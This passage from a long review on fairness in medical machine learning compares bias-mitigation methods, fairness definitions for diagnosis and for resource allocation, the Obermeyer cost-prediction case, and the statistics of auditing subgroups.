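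For example, a network trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays without disease wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points, which no fairness test at Stanford would have revealed.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a network when no data from the new hospital are available. Among networks with good overall AUC, those whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's group were fairer at other hospitals than those with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap at the other hospitals.

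### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons mostly confirm that standard training is hard to beat. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, suspected that earlier successes of bias mitigation were partly due to poorly tuned baselines. They spent more than 10,000 hours of computing on their benchmark, NH-Fair, tuning every method, including standard training. Two of its seven image datasets are medical, and both involve recognizing malignant skin lesions. The study compared age groups in HAM10000 and light and dark skin in Fitzpatrick17k.

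| Method | HAM10000: AUC | Worst group | Gap | Fitzpatrick17k: AUC | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.884 | 0.847 | 0.041 | 0.897 | 0.884 | 0.029 |
| Random augmentation | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.050 | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.025 |
| Bias Mimicking | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.030 | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.023 |
| GroupDRO | 0.877 | 0.840 | 0.050 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.019 |
| Gap penalty | 0.850 | 0.826 | 0.031 | 0.896 | 0.885 | 0.018 |

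Random augmentation, which alters training images at random and was not designed for fairness, gave the most consistent improvement. It did at least as well as standard training for both groups on all seven collections. On HAM10000, however, only the better-served group gained, so random augmentation was no better than standard training by the min-max definition and worse by group fairness.

Bias Mimicking, which resamples the training images, raised the worst group's AUC on both skin-image datasets but lowered worst-group accuracy on celebrity photographs. The gap penalty, which directly penalizes differences between groups, reduced the gap on HAM10000 by a quarter, but both age groups had a lower AUC than with standard training.

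*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 15 chest X-ray findings. Six strategies did not differ significantly in how much AUC varied between groups (*p* = 0.32), but one had a clearly lower AUC for the worst group than the others. By contrast, *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that replacing a network's last layer with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, made results fairer by sex, age and race without reducing accuracy. The method takes little compute and deserves wider testing, but Zong and colleagues warn that methods that look good on a few datasets often fail to stand out on many.

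Foundation models have not removed performance gaps between groups either. These large networks learn general features from huge collections of images, and developers then adapt them to particular tasks. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared ways of adapting one such model, Rad-DINO, to detect eight chest X-ray findings. The most elaborate adaptation had the highest AUC for all eight (0.855 for pneumonia, compared with 0.791 for the simplest), but it narrowed the gaps between groups for some findings and widened them for others.

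The results from Gupta and colleagues also weaken the advice to choose the network that reveals least about race. The version that used only Rad-DINO's early layers carried less information about race than the versions with later layers, yet it had one of the largest gaps. The study compared only six versions of one model on one dataset, and it measured gaps in AUC rather than in missed disease, so it doesn't overturn the correlation that Yang and colleagues found across many networks. Still, a developer cannot assume that a network carrying little information about race is fair.

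*Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) found that further training on the task made results less equal across age and sex in every model it tested except GLoRIA. The NH-Fair benchmark included a debiased version of CLIP, a general-purpose model, with no training on the task. Its gap between age groups on HAM10000 was only 2.2 points, about half that of standard training, but its AUC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing, so it performed poorly for both groups.

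### Changing the threshold

Changing how a classifier is trained may not fix harm that arises when its scores are turned into decisions. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines rare findings on chest X-rays. On 78,946 test images from the MIMIC collection, classifiers with standard training missed 86% of rare findings, and those trained with GroupDRO missed 89%. In the worst-served racial group, the figures were 96% and 98%.

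They then took another model and changed only its thresholds for rare findings. They chose the thresholds that found the most cases in the worst-served group while keeping at least 5% of flags correct. The miss rate fell from 87% to 74% overall and from 95% to 88% in the worst-served racial group, but flags for rare findings tripled, from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 examinations. When at least 10% of flags had to be correct, the model raised only 7.1 flags per 100 examinations, but the miss rate was 81%.

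On a smaller Vietnamese collection, the same step cut the miss rate from 47% to 27% but raised flags from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 examinations. GroupDRO also missed fewer rare findings there than standard training did (54% against 67%), but the test set had only 56 rare findings, so the uncertainty is large. Pham and colleagues present the thresholds as a way to measure the problem, not as a finished remedy. Their results show that a developer can reduce missed cases in the worst-served group without retraining, if doctors can handle the extra flags.

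### Adding real or synthetic data

Pfohl and colleagues concluded that helping a badly served group may require more data or better measurements. But more data do not always help. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained intensive-care models on 1,000 patients from one of twelve hospitals, then added 1,000 patients from another. Accuracy for Black patients rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points with the best choice of additional hospital and by 0.6 with the median choice, but fell by 4.1 with the worst.

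Adding data helped most when it brought the model's average prediction for a group closer to that group's actual rate of the outcome. The number of Black patients in the added data did not reliably predict the effect, nor did their similarity to those at the first hospital. Recalibrating the model afterwards improved the median result for Black patients to 1.5 points but made the worst result worse. Some of this variation must be due to chance, because each test used only 400 patients and in some hospitals about 2% of patients were Black.

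One of the clearest recent successes used synthetic images. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, deliberately biased the CheXpert data by linking sex to fluid around the lungs. In one setting, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had the condition. They trained an image generator on these data and had it produce X-rays with the opposite proportions, so that the real and synthetic images together made a balanced training set.

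They then tested the resulting classifiers on X-rays from Boston. Without synthetic images, the AUC was 0.873 and the gap between the best- and worst-served age groups was 0.087. Adding synthetic images raised the AUC to 0.890–0.897, depending on how the generator worked, and reduced the age gap to 0.052–0.077. The gap between the sexes fell only slightly, from 0.021 to about 0.019. The improvement therefore carried over to another hospital, although fairness often does not. But when the training data had complete labels and no artificial bias, synthetic images made almost no difference to AUC at Stanford (0.914 without them and 0.910–0.920 with them).

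### Why so many methods fail

Zong and colleagues suggest that methods fail on real medical data because each usually corrects one cause of bias, such as a shortage of patients from one group, while the data combine several. The success with synthetic images fits this explanation, since Ibrahim and colleagues had created the bias themselves and knew exactly what to undo. NH-Fair provides similar evidence from photographs of birds, where the background is a misleading clue to the species. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on these photographs but not on data about people.

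Wrong labels are especially hard to correct by training, and Zhang and colleagues found many in MIMIC-CXR. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) deliberately mislabeled the breast density of one subgroup in a set of mammograms. Sensitivity in that subgroup was 90% when the threshold was set using correct labels, but 52% when it was set using labels with the same bias as the training data.

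Small subgroups limit testing as well as training. About 160 of the 8,189 Black patients in the Stanford data died in hospital, and only a quarter of the patients were in the test set. The confidence interval for the AUC among Black patients ran from 0.77 to 0.87. An improvement of 0.01 or 0.02 could have gone undetected, so some of the negative results may be due to a lack of data rather than ineffective methods.

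Zong and colleagues also point out that researchers developed many of the methods for everyday photographs or tables of data. This can explain only part of the failure, since NH-Fair found that most methods had no reliable advantage on photographs of people either. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 83.5% with GroupDRO and 83.8% with standard training. Tuning the baseline carefully seems to matter more. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, could noticeably change both accuracy and fairness. A fairness method can therefore look successful if its developers tuned it more carefully than the standard model.

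### Failed methods and the definitions behind them

GroupDRO's failure to beat standard training does not count against min-max fairness, because a standard model already satisfies the definition when no other model does better for the worst-served group. The experiments do show that the definition is less demanding in practice, since a developer can often satisfy it about as well by balancing the data and choosing carefully among ordinary models as by using GroupDRO.

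The evidence against equalized odds is stronger, because the penalties achieved it and performance fell for every group. But the experiments only establish the size of this loss for particular methods and datasets, and Yang and colleagues showed that equalizing only the rate of missed disease can reduce AUC very little.

Individual and counterfactual fairness remain largely untested in this work. Tan, Hu and Zhang left both out of NH-Fair because they lacked a similarity measure and causal models. All the experiments used stored images or records, so they measured errors, not what happened to patients afterwards. An AUC can count a missed collapsed lung, which may kill the patient, the same as a missed harmless finding.

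## Diagnosis and resource allocation

The training experiments show the trade-offs of satisfying a fairness definition, but not which definition a hospital should aim for. Zong and colleagues think the choice depends on the task. They suggest that min-max fairness, which seeks the best result for the worst-served group, may suit diagnosis better than group fairness, but that group fairness matters when hospitals allocate scarce resources such as intensive care beds.

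### The argument for two standards

The argument has six steps. Zong and colleagues leave the second unstated, but their conclusion about diagnosis depends on it.

1. Doctors should do the best they can for patients and avoid harming them.
2. A correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another.
3. Making a classifier less accurate for the better-served group therefore harms that group and helps nobody.
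4. Group fairness permits this, and with large neural networks it is how developers typically reach equality. Min-max fairness gives them no reason to do it, so it suits diagnosis better.
5. Intensive care beds are limited, so a bed for one patient is a bed that another cannot have.
6. When one group can gain only what another loses, hospitals should try to reduce the disparity between groups, which is the aim of group fairness.

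The first four steps apply the leveling-down objection to diagnosis, and they are convincing wherever the second step is true. The sixth step is weaker. Scarcity removes one objection to equality, because another group can use what the first gives up, but it doesn't follow that equal shares are right. The number of beds is fixed, but their total benefit depends on who gets them. If the last bed goes to a patient who would have recovered anyway, that patient gains almost nothing, while another may die for lack of it.

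Zong and colleagues measure group fairness by the gap in AUC between groups, which also fits allocation poorly because it does not depend on who gets a bed. In the made-up population, the AUC is 0.75 in both groups, so the gap is zero, yet a hospital that ranks those patients by score can give every bed to group A.

### Two hundred scans for 300 patients

In the made-up population, the classifier flags 200 patients in group A, each with a 60% risk, and 100 in group B, each with a 55% risk. Suppose a hospital wants to offer them all a follow-up scan but has only 200 scans.

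| Rule | Scans for A | Scans for B | Ill patients found | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 200 | 0 | 120 | 60% | 0% |
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 115 | 30% | 55% |
| Equal sensitivity | 129 | 71 | about 116 | 39% | 39% |
| Lottery among the 300 | 133 | 67 | about 117 | 40% | 37% |
| No limit on scans | 200 | 100 | 175 | 60% | 55% |

Ranking by risk finds the most disease, but it gives group B no scans because that group's risk is five percentage points lower. Each scan moved from group A to group B finds 0.05 fewer ill patients on average, so the equal split finds only five fewer than ranking does, and equal sensitivity three or four fewer. Buying another 100 scans would find 55 more ill patients than ranking does with the current number, which is eleven times the difference between the best and the worst of the four rules.

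The loss looks larger if needless scans count too. A threshold of 50% implies that scanning a healthy patient does as much harm as finding an ill one does good. The expected net gain per scan is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in group A and 0.1 in group B. The equal split therefore lowers the total expected net gain from 40 to 30, a loss of 25%, although it finds only 4% fewer cases.

The equal split satisfies demographic parity and gives both groups a false positive rate of 5%. But it finds a much smaller share of the ill patients in group A, which has twice as many of them. Requiring equal sensitivity corrects this by giving group A more of the scans.

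Min-max fairness, applied to sensitivity, gives the same split of 129 and 71. Moving a scan from either group to the other would push the first group's sensitivity below 39%, so the lowest sensitivity can't rise. The two definitions give different results only when there are almost enough scans for every flagged patient. If the hospital scans only flagged patients, group B's sensitivity cannot exceed 55%, and it takes 283 scans to reach that level in both groups. With 290 scans, strict equality would leave about seven unused, while a min-max rule that also avoids waste would give them to group A. Even with unlimited scans, equality would deny them to 17 flagged patients in group A.

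When capacity is fixed, a hospital that cares about sensitivity has to choose between equal numbers of scans and equal chances of detection for the ill, but not between group and min-max fairness.

### Outcomes, performance and allocation

*Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes equal outcomes, equal performance and equal allocation. Equal outcomes means that both groups benefit similarly from the model or, in a stronger form, that the model also narrows existing differences in health. Equal performance means that the model is equally accurate for both groups, as measured by sensitivity, by sensitivity and specificity together, or by positive predictive value. Equal allocation means demographic parity, possibly after adjusting for differences in illness. Rajkomar and colleagues consider equal outcomes the most important.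 A hospital can check performance and allocation before using a model, but it may not know in advance whether the model will achieve equal outcomes.

They illustrate the choice with two cases. In the first, a program warns staff which inpatients are likely to need intensive care within six hours. If it misses a larger share of African American patients who deteriorate than of other patients who do, the hospital should aim for equal sensitivity. If its alerts are less often right for African American patients, staff may learn to ignore the alerts for them, which is a reason to aim for equal positive predictive value.

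In the second case, a hospital in the University of Chicago's system wanted to predict which patients could go home earliest, so that its few case managers could prevent delays for them. If living in a poor or predominantly African American neighborhood predicts a longer stay, the case managers will go mainly to patients from richer, mostly white areas. Rajkomar and colleagues use this case to explain equal allocation.

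They therefore agree with Zong and colleagues about scarce resources but not about diagnosis, for which they recommend equal performance without discussing min-max fairness. They do warn that leveling down (lowering accuracy for the better-served group) undermines the duty to benefit patients.

Apart from scarcity, equal allocation can be justified when a program's training data reflect unequal care. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of a program that automatically calls in a cardiac catheterization team for some emergency patients with chest pain. If doctors used to send too few African American women for this procedure, a program trained on their decisions will do the same. Equal allocation avoids this because it does not rely on the recorded decisions, and that reason can apply to any diagnosis. Rajkomar and colleagues add that the correction might send more women for a procedure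 they do not need, or that doctors might dismiss the extra alerts, so the net effect is uncertain.

An editorial published with their article, *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning* (Goodman, Goel and Cullen, 2018), calls the scheme difficult to implement. It proposes testing a program in a randomized trial, as medicine does with other poorly understood treatments. More people should be better off with the program than without, every identifiable group should get some benefit, and no group should be harmed to benefit another. Of the rules for allocating 200 scans, only ranking by risk fails these criteria, because group B gets nothing.

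### Diagnosis that uses scarce care

Reading one patient's image takes nothing from other patients, but the follow-up care usually does. A flagged patient may need a radiologist's time, a scan or an appointment with a specialist. When 300 flagged patients need scans and only 200 are available, the classifier is allocating care, even if its developers built it only to detect disease. Flagging more patients in one group then makes the other group wait longer.

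Emergency triage, whether by a nurse or a language model, combines diagnosis and resource allocation, because a patient's estimated severity of illness also determines their place in the queue. The intensive care warning in the first case of Rajkomar and colleagues is similar, since an alert about one patient is also a claim on a bed. A hospital can separate the two tasks by making the risk estimate as accurate as possible for every group, and then deciding openly how to allocate the beds.

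*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) distinguishes "polar" from "non-polar" predictions, which fits these cases better than the distinction between diagnosis and allocation. A prediction is polar if the patient would always prefer a result at one end of the scale. The prediction for a woman deciding about surgery for an ovarian tumor is non-polar. She and her surgeon both want an accurate score, because one that is too high or too low could lead to the wrong operation. A prediction used to allocate donated organs is polar. Everyone on the list wants to rank high, so their claims conflict. Some predictions are polar in the other direction, such as the risk that a parent will abuse a child, where nobody wants a high score.

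According to Paulus and Kent, questions of fairness between competing claims arise only for polar predictions, although biased data can harm patients whether or not a prediction is polar. By this standard, some diagnoses belong with allocation. If a positive test for a dangerous infection means compulsory quarantine, for example, healthy people have a strong interest in how false alarms are distributed across groups. In a milder example from Fletcher and colleagues, a clinic may prefer false alarms to missed cases when it tests for strep throat, which is common and easy to treat, but may prefer the opposite for HIV because of the stigma. Min-max fairness would then apply to missed cases in the strep throat test and to false alarms in the HIV test.

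The choice between equality and min-max fairness can also depend on factors other than scarcity. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, discuss a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care up to 12 hours ahead. They favor min-max fairness when the worst-served group is large or when errors put it at greater risk of serious complications. They would not correct very small differences, even statistically significant ones, because these are unlikely to disadvantage anyone noticeably.

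In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) give another argument for tolerating inequality in diagnosis. They defend using algorithms that are more accurate for traditionally disadvantaged groups than for others. Requiring equal performance would rule these out, but min-max fairness allows them if no available model does better for the group with the lower accuracy.

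### One threshold for everyone

*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues) objects to equalizing either flags or error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel) made the same argument more generally. When a threshold balances benefit against harm, people above it can expect to gain from the test and people below it can expect to lose. If a hospital lowers the threshold for one group, it tests people who will be worse off on average, and if it raises the threshold, it withholds the test from people who would benefit on average. Using one threshold on true risk for everyone avoids both problems.

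Coots and colleagues apply this to lung cancer screening, using a risk calculator and data from a large American screening trial. The recommended threshold is a 2% risk.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people above 2% | 62% | 74% | 36% | 35% |
| Share of people with lung cancer below 2% | 13% | 10% | 44% | 28% |
| Threshold that equalizes screening rates | 2% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
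| Threshold that equalizes miss rates | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Both kinds of equality would raise the threshold for Black people, although Black men have the highest rate of lung cancer of any group of American men. Some Black people would lose a scan they could expect to benefit from, and some low-risk Hispanic and Asian people would get one that is more likely to hurt them, for example by leading to an invasive biopsy.

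Training for equalized odds can cause the same shift without anyone choosing new thresholds, because it can worsen calibration. If a displayed risk of 2% corresponds to a true risk of 1.1% in one group and 2.3% in another, a doctor who follows the guideline unknowingly applies a different threshold to each group.

When capacity is unlimited, a single threshold also satisfies min-max fairness if the scores are exact, errors are weighted by the harm they do, and the harms and benefits are the same for everyone. Under these conditions, a single threshold gives the best decision for every patient, so every group, including the worst-served, has the lowest error possible with those scores. A patient for whom a biopsy is unusually dangerous needs a higher threshold, whatever their group.

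The argument for a single threshold is weaker when capacity is limited. With 200 scans for 300 patients, the hospital has to set the threshold above 55%, and the patients just below it would still gain from a scan. Moving a scan from group A to group B then harms one patient and helps another. A single threshold still finds the most disease in total, but a hospital can reasonably weigh that against the fact that group B gets no scans.

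### Need and benefit

A hospital can't tell from parity or risk how much good a scarce resource will do. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only forty units are available. If everyone gets four, all ten die, whereas if eight people get five each, those eight survive. Equality is a poor goal here because fewer than five units are useless to a patient. The hospital can still choose the eight fairly, for example by giving all ten the same chance.

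Allocating care by expected benefit can compound existing disadvantages. Coots and colleagues mention a lung cancer model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening, which seems closer to what matters than the risk of cancer. But Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and place of residence, so the model may give them lower priority. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* recommends comparing the clinical benefit that each subgroup gets from a model, and regards a larger benefit for a group with worse health as a way to narrow the gap.

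A hospital that allocates by need has to measure need, and an error in that measurement can outweigh the choice between definitions.

### A program that predicted costs

The best-documented example is a commercial program that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They obtained the program's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later health records. By industry estimates, health systems apply programs of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

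The program helped select patients for a scheme that gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Its score was a prediction of each patient's total medical costs in the next year, based on data from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The program automatically identified the highest-scoring 3% of patients for enrollment. For anyone in the top 45%, it prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrollment.

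The score was well calibrated as a prediction of costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

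The reason is that less is spent on Black patients who are equally ill. Their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to patients' distrust of doctors or doctors' bias.

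To measure the effect on enrollment, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real program could be expected to match that figure, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which could not be known in advance.

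Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new programs in the same way, again without race, to predict different outcomes. The table describes the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

| Predicted outcome | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
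| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the top 3% still accounted for similar shares of costs and illness. Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it tried predicting a combination of health and costs instead, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This improvement is much larger than the fairness methods in the training experiments usually achieved, and it required no new training method.

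### Which definitions would have caught it

The program was biased even though it left out race. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by testing calibration against illness, after calibration against costs had failed to reveal it. Testing for equal sensitivity would probably have revealed it too if the auditors had counted the sickest patients, rather than the most expensive, as the ones to find. Min-max fairness also depends on the choice of outcome, because a developer who minimized errors in predicting costs would have had no reason to change the program.

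Demographic parity would have been misleading here. Black patients made up 11.9% of the data but 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the program selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for White patients. An auditor who compared only these rates might have concluded that the program favored Black patients, and enforcing parity would have taken places from them. Comparing selection rates among equally ill patients, the adjusted form of equal allocation that Rajkomar and colleagues describe, would have shown that the program disadvantaged Black patients.

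Individual fairness would also have worked if it had judged patients' similarity by their illnesses rather than their past costs. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, doubt that similarity is easy to define when discrimination has already shaped the data, and suggest comparing each patient with a counterfactual version of themselves.

That comparison needs care here because race is connected with costs in two ways. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, but Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, and their average costs were higher, at $8,442 against $7,540. If an auditor changed a Black patient's race and everything that race affects, the patient might become healthier as well as get better care, and the predicted cost could fall. The program would then seem to favor Black patients.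 A path-specific test would keep the illnesses fixed and change only access to care. If the $1,801 spending gap between equally ill patients reflects unequal access, the predicted cost would rise, which would expose the bias.

### Individual and counterfactual fairness in each task

Individual fairness is a stricter requirement for allocation than for diagnosis. When the number of available scans sets the threshold, the patient at 55% loses nearly as much by missing a scan as the patient at 60% gains by getting one. The usual defense of a sharp threshold, that patients just above and just below it have little at stake, therefore fails.

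A lottery among the 300 flagged patients avoids this and finds only about three fewer ill patients than ranking. When similarity is measured by risk, the lottery satisfies the Lipschitz condition with *L* of about 1.5. A lottery is easier to defend here than in diagnosis because someone must go without a scan and the patients differ little in risk.

Whether counterfactual fairness is suitable depends more on how group membership affects the record than on whether the task is diagnosis or resource allocation. In the pollution example, removing the effect of group membership could delay a diagnosis and could also make patients lose a place in the queue for a scan. Correcting for missing specialist visits would help patients in both tasks.

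## Detecting bias by comparing subgroups

The usual way to check a classifier for bias is to measure its sensitivity, specificity or another rate in each subgroup. An auditor checking for group fairness then looks at the gaps between subgroups, while one checking for min-max fairness looks at the worst result. Both can find bias in a fair classifier or miss it in an unfair one, because the measured rates also depend on how many patients the test includes, which kinds of patients are in each subgroup and whether their recorded diagnoses are correct.

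### Too few patients

Suppose a classifier detects 80% of ill patients in a subgroup, and the test set contains 50 ill patients from that subgroup. The standard error of the measured sensitivity is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. About 95% of such tests give a result within 1.96 standard errors, or 11 points, of the true value, so a measured sensitivity of 70% or 90% would not be unusual. Halving this margin requires four times as many ill patients.

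Comparing two subgroups takes many more. If their true sensitivities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of ill patients needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For sensitivities of 80% and 75%, *n* is about 1,090 ill patients in each subgroup. With 50 in each, the same gap would be statistically significant in only about 9% of tests.

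These numbers include only patients with the disease, so if 10% of patients have it, the auditor needs about 10,900 patients from each subgroup. Even the largest public collections are too small for rare findings. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, 0.74% of the images of Black patients have a fracture label, according to Zhang and colleagues. That is about 435 images in the whole collection and 73 in the sixth that they set aside for testing. With 73 images, the margin of error at 80% sensitivity is 9 percentage points, and the true margin is wider because some patients had several images.

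Dividing the patients more finely also makes any classifier look worse by the min-max measure, because chance alone spreads the subgroups' results out and lowers the worst one. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of ill patients in each of ten subgroups, and the test includes 50 ill patients from each. On average, the lowest result will be about 71% and the highest about 88%, a gap of 17 points, even though the classifier serves all ten subgroups equally well. With 100 such subgroups, the lowest result will average about 65%.

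A confidence interval for each subgroup shows how uncertain its result is, but does not correct for selecting the lowest of many results. The auditor can correct for this by using half of the test patients to find the worst subgroup and the other half to measure it. In the example with ten subgroups, the second measurement would again be 80% on average, but with 25 ill patients its margin of error would be 16 points.

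Auditors can also demand stronger evidence when they make many comparisons. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing each subgroup at the 0.5% level lowers this to about 5%, but raises the number of ill patients needed to detect a gap between 80% and 75% from 1,090 to about 1,850 per subgroup.

Another remedy, shrinkage, moves each subgroup's result toward the overall average, and moves it further when the subgroup has fewer patients. If true sensitivities typically differ from the overall average of 80% by about 3 points, the best estimate for a subgroup with 50 ill patients and a measured sensitivity of 71% is 78%. But shrinkage also makes the classifier look better than it is for a small subgroup that it serves badly.

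Recent work on combined subgroups shows how hard such results are to interpret. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a toolkit for auditing combinations of attributes and tests it on a model that predicts which patients will need glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis, using the records of 3,880 participants in All of Us, an American research program.

| Subgroup | Patients in the test | Sensitivity |
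|---|---|---|
| White women | 238 | 78% |
| Black men | 130 | 72% |
| Black women | 170 | 66% |
| White men | 247 | 45% |

Sensitivity differed by 8 points between the two races and by 17 points between women and men, but by 33 points across the four combinations of race and sex, so an audit of race alone would have missed most of the disparity.

Some of that increase comes from dividing the patients into more, smaller groups. If 18.7% of each subgroup had surgery, as in the whole cohort, each sensitivity is estimated from only 24 to 46 patients. Even if four subgroups of this size had identical true sensitivities, the highest and lowest estimates would differ by about 17 points on average. But assuming the same surgery rate, the gap between white women and white men is more than three times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance.

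Souligne and Subbian also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the patients' group labels many times to see how large the gaps become when group membership is irrelevant. The observed gaps were not unusually large compared with the shuffled ones. This is weak evidence against bias, because the test uses error rates that a model estimates from patients' records, and Souligne and Subbian warn that it can miss real bias when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome.

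Very small subgroups can produce extreme differences in error rates. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that one model's miss rate for tracheostomy tubes differed by 100 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Only 163 images showed such a tube, and about 14 of them came from the younger group if the patients' ages matched those in the whole collection. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the same patients, can't show the uncertainty in such a case. If a classifier misses all three patients in a tiny subgroup, it also misses all of them in every resample, so the interval has no width.

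### Different kinds of patients

Testing more patients reduces sampling error but not the effect of case mix. Case mix is the mixture of low-risk and high-risk patients, or of easy and difficult cases, in each subgroup. In the made-up population, error rates differ between the groups even though every score is exact. An auditor who treated unequal error rates as proof of bias would therefore reject scores that nobody could improve.

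Looking only at the worst result would also mislead. The same classifier is min-max fair if one counts all wrong decisions, but group A's error rate alone does not show whether another model would do better.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which measures would be equal across groups under an ideal model, depending on why the groups differ. An ideal model gives each patient the true risk for someone with the same recorded information, which may or may not include the patient's group. Pfohl and colleagues assume that the recorded diagnoses are correct, that the data represent the patients who will use the model, and that fairness means predicting accurately for every group.

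The table gives their four basic scenarios with medical examples. The last two columns describe the ideal model.

| Scenario | Example | Does a score mean the same risk in both groups? | Are sensitivity and specificity equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group has more smokers, but smokers have the same risk in both | Yes | Not in general |
| Outcome shift | The records look alike, but an unrecorded exposure raises one group's risk | Only if the model uses the group | Not in general |
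| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Only if the model uses the group | Only if the model does not use the group |
| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but causes different symptoms | Only if the model uses the group | Not in general |

When several of these differences occur together, the ideal model behaves as it does under outcome shift. None of the four scenarios guarantees that it will have equal results across subgroups on every measure. Calibration is the most consistent measure, because an ideal model that uses group membership passes a calibration comparison in all four. Equal sensitivity and specificity are guaranteed only under label shift, where any model that ignores group membership has them, even if it is inaccurate.

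Under label shift, comparing sensitivity between groups can be badly misleading. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, and 20% of one group and 10% of the other are ill. In both groups, a sign on an X-ray appears in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Two models score the patients who have the sign, and doctors flag anyone who scores above 50%.

| Model | Score in group A | Score in group B | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B |
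|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the group | 58.5% | 58.5% | 80% | 80% |
| With the group | 66.7% | 47.1% | 80% | 0% |

The second model is more accurate, because 47.1% is the true risk for patients in group B who have the sign. If 50% is the right threshold, flagging these patients does more harm than good on average. But an auditor who compared sensitivities would accept the first model and reject the second.

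Simulations supported the theory. Group information improved predictions in every scenario except covariate shift, unless the rest of the record already identified the group. Sensitivity and specificity did not both improve, and often one rose while the other fell, so neither alone showed that the model had improved. Net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives, improved.

### Comparisons that allow for case mix

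Since even an ideal model can have unequal results, Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the ordinary one:

1. Choose a control variable that might explain the gap. It can be the information in the record, the diagnosis or the model's score.
2. Weight the patients in the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in the subgroup.
3. Compare the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in the subgroup. If the two are equal, the control variable explains the gap.

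Suppose a classifier detects 90% of ill patients under 60 and 60% of older ill patients in both group A and group B. If 70% of the ill patients in group A are under 60, compared with 30% in group B, sensitivity is 81% in group A and 69% in group B. Weighting all the ill patients to match group B's age distribution also gives a sensitivity of 69%, so age explains the whole 12-point gap.

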